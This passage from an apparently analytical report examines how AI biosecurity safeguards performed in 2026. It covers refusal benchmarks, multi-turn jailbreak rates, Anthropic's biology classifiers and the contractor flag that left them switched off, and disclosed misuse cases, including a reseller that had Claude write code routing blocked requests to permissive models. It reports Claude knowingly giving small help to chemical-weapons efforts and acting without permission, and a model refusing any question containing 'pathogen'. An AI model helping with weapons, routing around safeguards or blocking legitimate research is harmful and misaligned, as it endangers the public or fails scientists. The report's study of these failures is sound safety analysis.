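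Marshall and colleagues also calculated how much an attacker could gain by trying several models. The most permissive model alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the general lead of closed models over open ones at about four months, and argues that strong guardrails on closed models offer little practical security while capable open models answer freely.

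"Little" may be too strong. In the earlier invented calculation, perfect guardrails on closed models still prevented more than a third of the extra attacks, given a four-month lead. The 379 answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody checked whether they were right. Marshall and colleagues counted any answer that gave the substance of what the user had asked for, even incompletely, and they describe their scores as a measure of refusal policy. Neither they nor the RefusalBench researchers tried any jailbreaks. A model that refuses 96% of plain questions might still answer a determined expert within minutes, which is why *AI Security Leaderboard* and AISI measure an attacker's costs or hours instead.

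### Agents and hidden hazards

Both tests used single questions, but biologists increasingly use models as agents, which open files, run software and work through a task in many steps. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. The wording of the invented tasks did not reveal the hazard, so an agent had to examine the accompanying biological data to find it.

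The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, with three runs per task. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly all of them refused routine work more often than hazardous work, so most would have a J below zero. One of the routine tasks was to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as people do when they develop antivenom. A filter that reacts to the word "toxin" could block that task and pass a dangerous one that never uses the word.

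Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals mostly follow the wording of a request. They cite a correlation of 0.91 between combinations' refusal rates on routine tasks and on hazardous ones. This is limited support, because the correlation would also be high if some companies were stricter than others about everything. Better evidence is that companies' filters produced most of the refusals before the agent had reasoned about the data, when the filters had little to go on except the wording. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%.

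Attackers have a reason to avoid a pathogen's ordinary name that honest scientists don't have. The extra refusals therefore fall mainly on honest scientists, whom the guardrail was never meant to stop.

More reasoning might help agents reject hazardous tasks. In another version of the test, the researchers asked agents to judge whether each task should go ahead, without doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when told to do the work. The gain is small, and filters blocked so many requests that few cases were left to judge. It is also easier for an agent to spot danger when asked to look for it than when working on something else.

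Some of the routine tasks carried some risk, and Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that an ideal agent would accept every one. They also did not measure whether completing a hazardous task would have helped a real attacker. They studied what triggers a refusal, and their results on that are fairly convincing.

### Claude at the keyboard

Anthropic had found a different problem with agents in February. In new tests of Claude's ability to operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", according to Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*. In some cases the models knowingly gave a little help to efforts to develop chemical weapons.

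The agents in the biology test often seem to have missed the danger, but here Claude apparently recognised it and helped anyway, so better detection by the model would not fix this failure.

Mismatched generalisation is a likely explanation. If most of the examples that teach a model to refuse are conversations, it learns to decline when a person asks a harmful question in a chat. When the model operates a computer, the same purpose may be spread over a series of ordinary actions, such as opening a page or filling in a form, and none of them closely resembles the questions in its training. Shallow refusals are another possible reason, since a mouse click has no opening words for safety training to change. Qi and colleagues studied much smaller models, however, so this second explanation is only a guess about Claude.

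In the chat tests, Opus 4.6 refused every dual-use prompt in RefusalBench and 94.1% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER. Those results are little evidence of how it behaves when it uses a computer. If filters produced many of the refusals, the results may also be weak evidence of what the model itself learned to refuse in chat.

The help Anthropic found was small and came up in the company's own tests, and Axios gives no figure for how often it happened. The finding is in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which is mainly about harm from a model's own actions. The report excludes deliberate misuse by people, so it doesn't estimate what an attacker could have gained. Anthropic also reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 that the model was sometimes too ready to take risky actions on a computer without permission. The company judged that none of the unwanted behaviour it had found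 was serious enough to affect the release, and released Opus 4.6 with its ASL-3 protections. Those protections matter more if the model's own refusals are weaker when it acts as an agent.

### Asking again, in a conversation

People can also get past a refusal over several messages. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for the technology company Cisco, using both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker adapted to each reply. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2% to 65% of the time and conversations succeeded 8% to 88% of the time.

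| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The models ranked very differently on single-prompt and multi-turn tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally resistant to single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. One setting roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok.

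The result for Amazon's model is a reason to be cautious about comparing the two tests. An attacker with several turns can do anything an attacker with one turn can, so more turns should not make a model safer. The fall from 34.1% to 7.9% presumably reflects differences in the requests or methods the two tests used. If so, the rise for GPT-5.4 doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone, though persistence probably explains a good part of it.

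These figures are success rates for a mixture of harms that included hate speech, murder and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, but news coverage gave the impression that they were for biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* put the 88% in its headline. It also relayed a Wall Street Journal report, which may well be true, that Cisco's researchers had drawn information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Success rates ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder. Cisco made about five attacks per model on most subjects, too few to give a reliable rate for any one model on any one weapon.

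Conley and Chang also tested the models without the instructions and filters that companies add to finished products. Cisco concluded that protection has to move outside the model, into monitoring and filters. Cisco sells such products, but its conclusion fits what Anthropic and AISI had found by other methods.

### Was the answer any good?

Cisco recorded an attack as a success if the attacker met the test's goal, and as a failure otherwise. For a success to provide uplift, the answer would also have to be accurate, useful for a step the person was stuck on, and not already available from a quick search.

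The earlier evidence on accuracy is mixed. Good jailbreaks can leave a strong model's answers largely intact, but novices in the 2025 laboratory trial often got wrong advice without any jailbreak. Experts have judged some real users' conversations with ChatGPT dangerously accurate, but Cisco's percentages don't measure how common such answers are.

Usefulness and novelty are harder to judge because they depend on the person asking. An accurate summary of a textbook chapter could save a beginner an afternoon but contain nothing new for a virologist. A short answer about why an experiment keeps failing may look dull to a grader but save the person who asked months of work. None of these tests measured how much an answer would help the person asking, and a simple count of refusals gives both answers the same weight.

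An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. A tester puts 100 questions to two models. Sixty are harmless, thirty sound alarming but have answers in any good textbook, and ten would help an attacker past a step that stops most people.

| Kind of question | Number asked | Refused by model A | Refused by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| Alarming, but in textbooks | 30 | 29 | 13 |
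| Real help with a hard step | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 36 | 25 |

Model A refuses 36% of all the questions and model B refuses 25%. Model A also looks better with the harmless questions left out, refusing 75% of the other 40 against model B's 55%, and it has the higher J, 0.65 against 0.50. But model A answers nine of the ten questions that matter and model B answers one, so an attacker who needs five of those answers can get them from model A but not from model B.

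This assumes that both models answer correctly. If eight of model A's nine answers are wrong and model B's single answer is right, each model gives the attacker one correct answer, although the attacker may also lose time to model A's mistakes. Model B would also lose most of its advantage if a persistent attacker got it to answer six more of the hard questions after a few turns of conversation, for a total of seven.

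A tester could catch the problem by reporting results for each subject, grading the answers for accuracy and repeating the test with jailbreaks. Marshall and colleagues already report results by subject and plan to add grading and jailbreaks.

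## Blocking most biology questions in the strongest models, June to November 2026

A company that can't reliably tell dangerous biology questions from harmless ones can block nearly all biology questions. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026, when it released one new model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had a classifier that blocked almost every biology question. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of vetted partners.

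A year earlier, with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had tried to block help with weapons and allow ordinary biology questions. It became stricter because the new model could help a different kind of attacker.

### From novices to experts

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain a known type of weapon, much the same ability that Anthropic could no longer rule out for Opus 4. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new type of weapon.

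Anthropic's safeguards argument of May 2025 was mainly about novices working on long projects. A team of trained biologists may be stuck on only one or two problems, so a few answers could be enough. They can also recognise a bad answer, and their questions look like ordinary research because honest scientists ask the same ones. The same safeguards could therefore be adequate against novices but inadequate against experts.

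Anthropic thinks well-resourced groups would gain little from AI help with known weapons, since they could already make them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) disagrees, arguing that making these weapons much easier to produce still matters.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic broke the danger from new weapons into three steps. These are its estimates, as thezvi summarises them:

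| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A given group attempts it | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt produces something much worse than Covid-19 | 1% | 10% |
| The group uses it, or it escapes, within a decade | 5% | 20% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a chance of between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. Ten such groups would give the overall range thezvi reports, from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade.

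The two ends differ by a factor of 400, so a company can't use the estimate to decide how strong its safeguards need to be. The estimate does show that a model could matter most by making attempts more likely to succeed. If AI help raised the chance of success from 1% to 10%, the total risk would rise tenfold, even if nobody else became interested in such weapons. thezvi thinks several of the estimates are too low, especially the one for accidental release.

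### A "much less clear" judgement

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

Some of the strongest evidence came from a crop-protection exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with someone skilled at using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented plant disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that plans like these would take 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

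Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could substitute for specialist knowledge on at least some tasks. That is a reasonable reading, but every team had the model, so the exercise can't show whether the specialists would have won without it. There were also only six teams, so a modest advantage for specialists could easily have gone unnoticed. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

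Other tests showed clearer limits. Five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. Reviewers said the model rarely produced new ideas and often chose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. It sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried on anyway. Anthropic said it placed the model below CB-2 mainly because of its weak ideas and poor strategic judgement. The company had not tested the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it did not know whether they would work.

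These weaknesses offer less protection against a well-funded team than against a novice. Participants needed expertise to separate the model's promising ideas from its speculation, and Anthropic found that people who knew more got more out of it. A team with several good biologists could supply much of the judgement the model lacks. Still, a model that experts have to keep correcting doesn't replace a world-leading specialist, so Anthropic's conclusion follows from its definition of CB-2.

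That definition had recently become narrower. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold for new weapons used to cover any model that could "significantly help" the relevant groups. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds much like the old threshold.

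thezvi considers the new definition a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help. thezvi also argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when a particular crossing seems harmless, because the point of a threshold is to commit in advance. This criticism seems right. Anthropic did restrict biology in Fable 5 anyway, but it did so on its own judgement, and a company under more commercial pressure might judge differently.

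The classifiers also do nothing against someone who steals the weights. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security for Mythos 5 and acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that tried hard could have "a significant chance" of getting the model's biological abilities without the classifiers. It did not think such states were currently prioritizing this.

Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic placed it below CB-2 too, "with some uncertainty", and gave its public version, Fable 5.1, the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the threshold. But they thought the decision relied too much on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

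The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated what the model could do. People had two to three hours to design RNA sequences, while the model had a two-hour limit and about $50 of computing. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times as many resources. Their strongest objection was that Anthropic had not asked outside evaluators to check its conclusions about chemical and biological risk. The reviewers' own agreement offers only limited reassurance, because they had only the evidence that Anthropic chose to publish.

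### Blocking first, refining later

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company started with a broad classifier because developing a precise one first would have delayed the public release by weeks or months. Blocking almost all biology let people use Fable 5 for everything else in the meantime. It also let Anthropic start selling the model sooner, though holding it back would have been at least as safe.

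When the classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the system sends it to the newest Claude Opus model and tells the user which model answered. For developers who build their own products on Fable 5, the system blocks flagged requests by default and gives a reason, but developers can choose to have the requests sent to another model instead. The older ASL-3 classifiers, which target help with weapons, also remain in place.

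A broad classifier has an easier task than a narrow one because it only has to detect biology, which is usually obvious, and not whether the person asking means harm. An attacker then has to hide a question's subject as well as its purpose. This partly addresses the problem Wintermute and colleagues found, that alarming words triggered filters while hazards not revealed by the wording were missed. Someone might still get past a broad classifier by presenting a biological problem as a plain data-analysis task.

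Fallback makes this strictness easier to tolerate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict setting misses one dangerous request in 1,000 but flags 80% of harmless biology questions. A looser setting misses one dangerous request in 50 and flags 10% of the harmless questions. If the system refused every flagged request, the strict setting would make it nearly useless to a biology student. With fallback, the student usually gets an answer from a weaker model instead.

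On 7 August Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help many more people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

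The 85% figure measures convenience and provides almost no evidence about safety. Nearly everyone who asks about biology is harmless, so a classifier that missed more attackers would produce almost the same figure. If the original classifier flagged 900,000 requests and ten of them were dangerous (both numbers are hypothetical), letting all ten through would change the figure by about 0.001 percentage points. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not say how often it failed to do so.

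### When the weaker model catches up

Fallback withholds only the extra help that the stronger model could give. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities too, so a novice whose question goes to Opus 5 still reaches a model that might help with a known weapon. The ASL-3 classifiers and the model's own refusals then have to prevent that help. Fallback is mainly a defence against experts who want help that only the strongest model can give.

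The gap between the models can also close quickly. Anthropic's product page for the version released in November, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, includes results for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common task in drug development.

| Model | Protein-design score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 79.1% |
| Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 82.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5, the newer model, did better on this test than the restricted model from September. The test measures only one useful laboratory skill, which is a poor measure of how much a model could help with weapons, and the public version of Opus 5.5 has safeguards. But a company that sends risky questions to a weaker model has to check that each new version of that model is still weak enough. Most of the misuse that Anthropic (2026) disclosed for December 2025 to August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet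 and Opus models, though Fable 5 was public for only part of that time.

Part of the reason is that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after launch over a problem unrelated to biology. The US government was concerned about a possible jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards and ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned off both models for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The government later lifted the controls, and Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reported that Anthropic was preparing to restore access worldwide.

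### What scientists lost

Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 partly as a tool for drug discovery. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that it would send questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the range of biology questions sent to the older model "sometimes comically" broad.

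The August revision mostly helped patients, students and healthcare workers. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. This is hard to fix because legitimate research can involve dangerous germs and toxins, as Anthropic's own examples show. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

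Anthropic's own researchers had more freedom than public users. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes results the company got with a combination of Mythos and Opus models while it was blocking life science research in its most capable public model.

The safeguards seem to have little effect on scientists in other fields. On a general test of scientific work at a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes differences of this kind to tasks that the safeguards interrupted. The safeguards mostly affect biologists, and nobody has published an estimate of how much research they have delayed or prevented.

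### Judging the person as well as the question

A better classifier can't fully separate an honest virologist from an attacker if both can ask the same question. Trusted access adds information about who is asking. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers more permissive biology safeguards. IntuitionLabs, a company with a blog on AI in the life sciences, described the program as invitation-only for Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

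An attacker who wants this access has to pass the vetting, join an approved organisation or take over someone's account, which is probably much harder than rewording a question. But the protection is only as good as the vetting, and anyone who passes gets the most useful model with the fewest restrictions.

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it trained to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions.

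In biology research, Anthropic starts with strict safeguards and relaxes them for people who show that they are trustworthy. OpenAI's feature tightens safeguards for people who look dangerous, so it can miss an attacker who has not yet attracted attention or who opens a new account. For a rare but catastrophic harm, starting strict seems safer, though it hinders legitimate users more because it also restricts honest scientists who haven't been verified.

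This comparison covers only one part of each company's protections, and the evidence doesn't show whose biology safeguards are better overall. OpenAI's overview focuses on hacking, where Astra reached the company's "Critical" threshold, and gives no separate jailbreak results for biology. There is also no shared measure of the models' ability, because Anthropic's November table has no protein-design scores for Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

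### Conversations that bypassed the classifiers

Anthropic disclosed a more basic failure in its August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on any conversations on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

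The cause was a software flag meant only for Anthropic's internal use. It switched off the blocking and kept the conversations out of the logs that reviewers normally check. Outside vendors had hired and vetted the contractors. According to Anthropic, many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes.

A classifier's accuracy matters only for the traffic it reads. Let c be the share of dangerous requests that reach the classifier, and let m be the share of those that it misses. The share that gets past is then:

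c × m + (1 − c)

If the classifier screens 99% of dangerous requests and misses one in 1,000 of those, about 1.1% of all dangerous requests get past, nearly all because they were never screened. Making the classifier ten times more accurate would lower that only to about 1.01%, while screening half of the unscreened requests as well would lower it to about 0.6%.

In this invented example, the uncovered traffic is a fixed share of the total, but attackers can look for access that the classifiers don't cover. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance testing models for weaknesses, and would then not have needed to jailbreak the classifiers. thezvi similarly concludes that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them instead.

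The gap also limits what Anthropic's earlier evidence shows. In February 2026 the company reported no publicly known universal jailbreak in the nine months since it introduced the classifiers. Throughout that time, the classifiers were off for tens of thousands of contractors. The bounty hunters were testing the guarded version of Claude, so even a perfect record in those tests could not have revealed the gap.

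After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written in the affected conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations might have been dual use.

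This is fairly good evidence that contractors doing ordinary work did not misuse the models on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about contractors paid to attack the models, a role Anthropic thought an attacker might have sought. Someone in that role could have asked for dangerous help as part of the job. Staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts, and even with no misuse in those 30, the full set could still, at 95% confidence, include up to about 35 that contain misuse. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 to recognise dangerous requests, including any that looked like ordinary research.

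Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Their length is more reassuring about novices, who would need sustained help, than about experts who needed only a few answers. Anthropic also said the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist. It has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, because the February report had not considered the feedback platforms.

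Anthropic disclosed another incident involving vendors, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biology questions. An outsider reported the problem to Anthropic in April, and the company contained it within 90 minutes. thezvi reports that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

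Both failures involved people who already had some kind of special access, which is a concern for a strategy that increasingly relies on such access. A verification program can check people much more carefully than these vendors did, but it also creates more routes around the standard safeguards that the company has to track. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly to encourage other developers to look for similar gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable, which may mean that rivals' safeguards have better coverage or that nobody has checked.

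## Misuse that companies detected, disclosed July to September 2026

Most of the evidence on how guardrails fail comes from people paid or invited to test them. In July and September 2026, a newspaper investigation and a report by Anthropic described requests from ordinary users instead. Some users wanted poisons, and others were scientists studying dangerous viruses and toxins.

### What people asked ChatGPT

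On 25 July the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since OpenAI upgraded it in summer 2025. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the investigation, which drew on current and former employees of AI companies and on researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most requests were about poisons.

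Specialists in biology and terrorism later read the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could have followed some of the instructions. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026), a Korean account of the investigation, points out that not everyone who asked a dangerous question got an answer that good. The number who did has not been disclosed, and nobody has confirmed whether these users were planning a crime or just seeing what ChatGPT would say.

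The experts checked whether the answers were right, which most refusal tests don't do. But the Journal learned of their verdict from unnamed people, and an accurate answer provides uplift only if the user couldn't easily have found it elsewhere. Pearl suspects that reliable books are still more dangerous than chatbots. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* leaves open whether chatbots create new risks or only make existing information easier to find.

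Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* covers a separate set of more than a dozen exchanges, which researchers shared with the New York Times. OpenAI defended one of its model's answers on similar grounds, saying it did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has advised OpenAI and Anthropic, worries more about chatbots combining scientific guidance with strategic planning, which a book can't do for a particular reader.

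The investigation is weak evidence about mass-casualty attacks because most of the ChatGPT users asked about poisons, which usually threaten a few people at a time. It is better evidence that OpenAI's guardrails failed in ordinary use. It can't be used to estimate L, the share of serious attackers who get usable help, because that would require knowing how many of the users were serious and how many of those got usable help.

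### What OpenAI knew

In 2022 OpenAI's staff did not think ChatGPT was good at these subjects, according to 이, but the company later had several warnings. By 2024 internal tests had shown that a long conversation could draw out increasingly dangerous biological guidance. The Next Web reports that employees predicted in 2025 that models might soon give meaningful help to people with little training in biology. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a High risk rating in August 2025. The Decoder reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, and that OpenAI nevertheless lowered the rating that autumn.

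The lower rating is hard to interpret. OpenAI had applied the High label only as a precaution, so it could reasonably have removed it if later evidence was reassuring. Accurate answers about poisons would not prove that GPT-5 had reached the High threshold. But they showed that dangerous answers were getting through, so it would have been a poor time to relax any safeguards that depended on the rating. The accounts are also hard to reconcile, since The Next Web describes GPT-5 as rated High and doesn't mention a change.

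Executives at the company whose safeguards let poisoners' questions through had reportedly told staff that its models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. The concern was partly commercial, but the problem was real. Earlier in 2026, restrictions on Claude, another company's model, hindered the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention while it was tracing a virus outbreak on a cruise ship. According to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), Claude would not answer questions containing the word "pathogen".

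### Banned but not reported

OpenAI banned the users the Journal described but did not report any of them to the authorities. Digi.no says one of them got detailed guidance on a poison and then talked about wanting to kill family members. OpenAI told the Journal it refers users to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible. No US law directly required such reports. In May 2026, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report evidence of dangerous threats.

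A person may still be dangerous after a company bans their account. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a legal column, describes a case unrelated to biology. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT account over activity related to gun violence and did not tell the police. Eight months later, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher standard for telling the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community for not alerting the police, and the victims' families and the provincial government have sued. The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI was legally responsible, or whether a report would have prevented the killings.

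정 also notes that a company that searches its users' conversations for danger may take on more legal responsibility than one that never looks. If courts confirm that, a company could reduce its legal risk by learning less about how people misuse its models.

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many involved biology. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT would be more cautious about sharing information that could be misused when a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence. This should catch someone who talks about killing their family, but not a scientist who discusses only science.

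### Five accounts that looked like science

On 10 September Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. It withheld the names of the researchers in these cases, their institutions and countries, and the organisms and toxins involved.

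| User | What the safety classifier did | Claude model | Help from Claude, as Anthropic describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists using a reseller's platform | Blocked requests for help with a grant application | Not stated | Later, editing of research documents |
| A researcher at a credible institution | Blocked high-risk work on stronger models | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Limited, mainly clerical |
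| A customer of another reseller, applying for a grant for a state-associated laboratory | Allowed the work | Opus 5 | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Allowed nearly all the work | Not stated | Building a collection of natural toxins and software to design new ones |
| A researcher in a national programme | Allowed nearly all the work | Not stated | Redesigning toxins and writing progress reports |

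Anthropic explicitly estimated uplift only for the researcher who used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. It said that Claude's help across all the dual-use work the company had found ranged from organising documents to speeding up research.

### Blocked users went elsewhere

The reseller's platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and it hid where its traffic came from. Many of the scientists were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange related to the application.

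It found that the platform's developer saw academic researchers as customers who disliked being blocked, and so had arranged for a model from one of Anthropic's competitors to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's fallback sends flagged requests to a weaker Claude model, which Anthropic can still monitor. The developer's fallback sent them to a more permissive model, and only the competitor could know how much that model helped.

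Anthropic banned the accounts, had partners take down the relay networks, and notified government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers could still reach Claude through other firms whose arrangements with Anthropic left no record of what users wrote.

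After the ban, the developer made the rerouting more thorough, so that biology questions went straight to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code. The developer had presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals, and a classifier that looks for dangerous biology is unlikely to block a programming task. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the resulting documents, which described the work in more harmless-sounding terms than the grant application had.

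Clymer and colleagues' worked safety case counts the time an attacker needs to open a new account as part of the protection. A few days is a small delay for a research project that takes years. But this operator was in the business of supplying access, so a novice working alone would probably need longer. The novice could also buy access from the operator, and then banning any one user would hardly matter.

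The researcher at a credible institution spent several weeks, and sent thousands of messages, making early plans for work with another dangerous virus. Anthropic says its classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. These models helped with data analysis, ideas for the study, its design, and writing it up. Anthropic called this mainly clerical help and thought a stronger model would have helped substantially more.

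That seems plausible, though "clerical" understates help with designing a study. The weaker models also refuse far fewer dangerous questions, as BioTIER found. An expert who can spot a weak model's mistakes may still save a lot of time by using it.

Still, in this case, unlike the virologists', Anthropic could estimate how much help its block had prevented, because the stronger and weaker models were both its own.

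### What the classifier allowed

The Opus 5 user was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers sharing a reseller's account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, this user got a full draft of a grant application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and backup plans. The classifier did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen what makes the virus harmful.

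The virologists had also wanted a grant application. They said in their request that they would make a virus more harmful, and the classifier blocked it, while the Opus 5 user described a harmless purpose and got the application. A classifier can act on such a difference only if people describe their work honestly.

Fallback would not have helped here either, because in August 2026 Fable 5 was sending virology questions to Opus 5, the model that wrote this application.

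Both researchers who worked on toxins described their work mostly in medical terms. One wanted to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the resulting software could also have helped design harmful compounds. The other wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and asked it to keep the descriptions of the toxins and proteins vague. That request might be a sign of something sinister, or it might be how a scientist in a state programme normally protects confidential work.

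Anthropic says the classifier let the toxin research through "by design". It was built to stop novices from getting the information they would need to make known weapons capable of causing a catastrophe. These users were trained scientists working on new compounds, so making the classifier more accurate at that task would not have stopped them.

Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it did not need to decide whether their biology research was acceptable. If they had been living in a supported country, Anthropic might have had no clear rule to ban them under.

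### Why the text of a question can't settle intent

Anthropic's conclusion is that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use science, so it can't both allow the beneficial work and prevent the harmful work. This is a stronger claim than saying that today's classifiers make mistakes. A little probability shows why better reading would not be enough:

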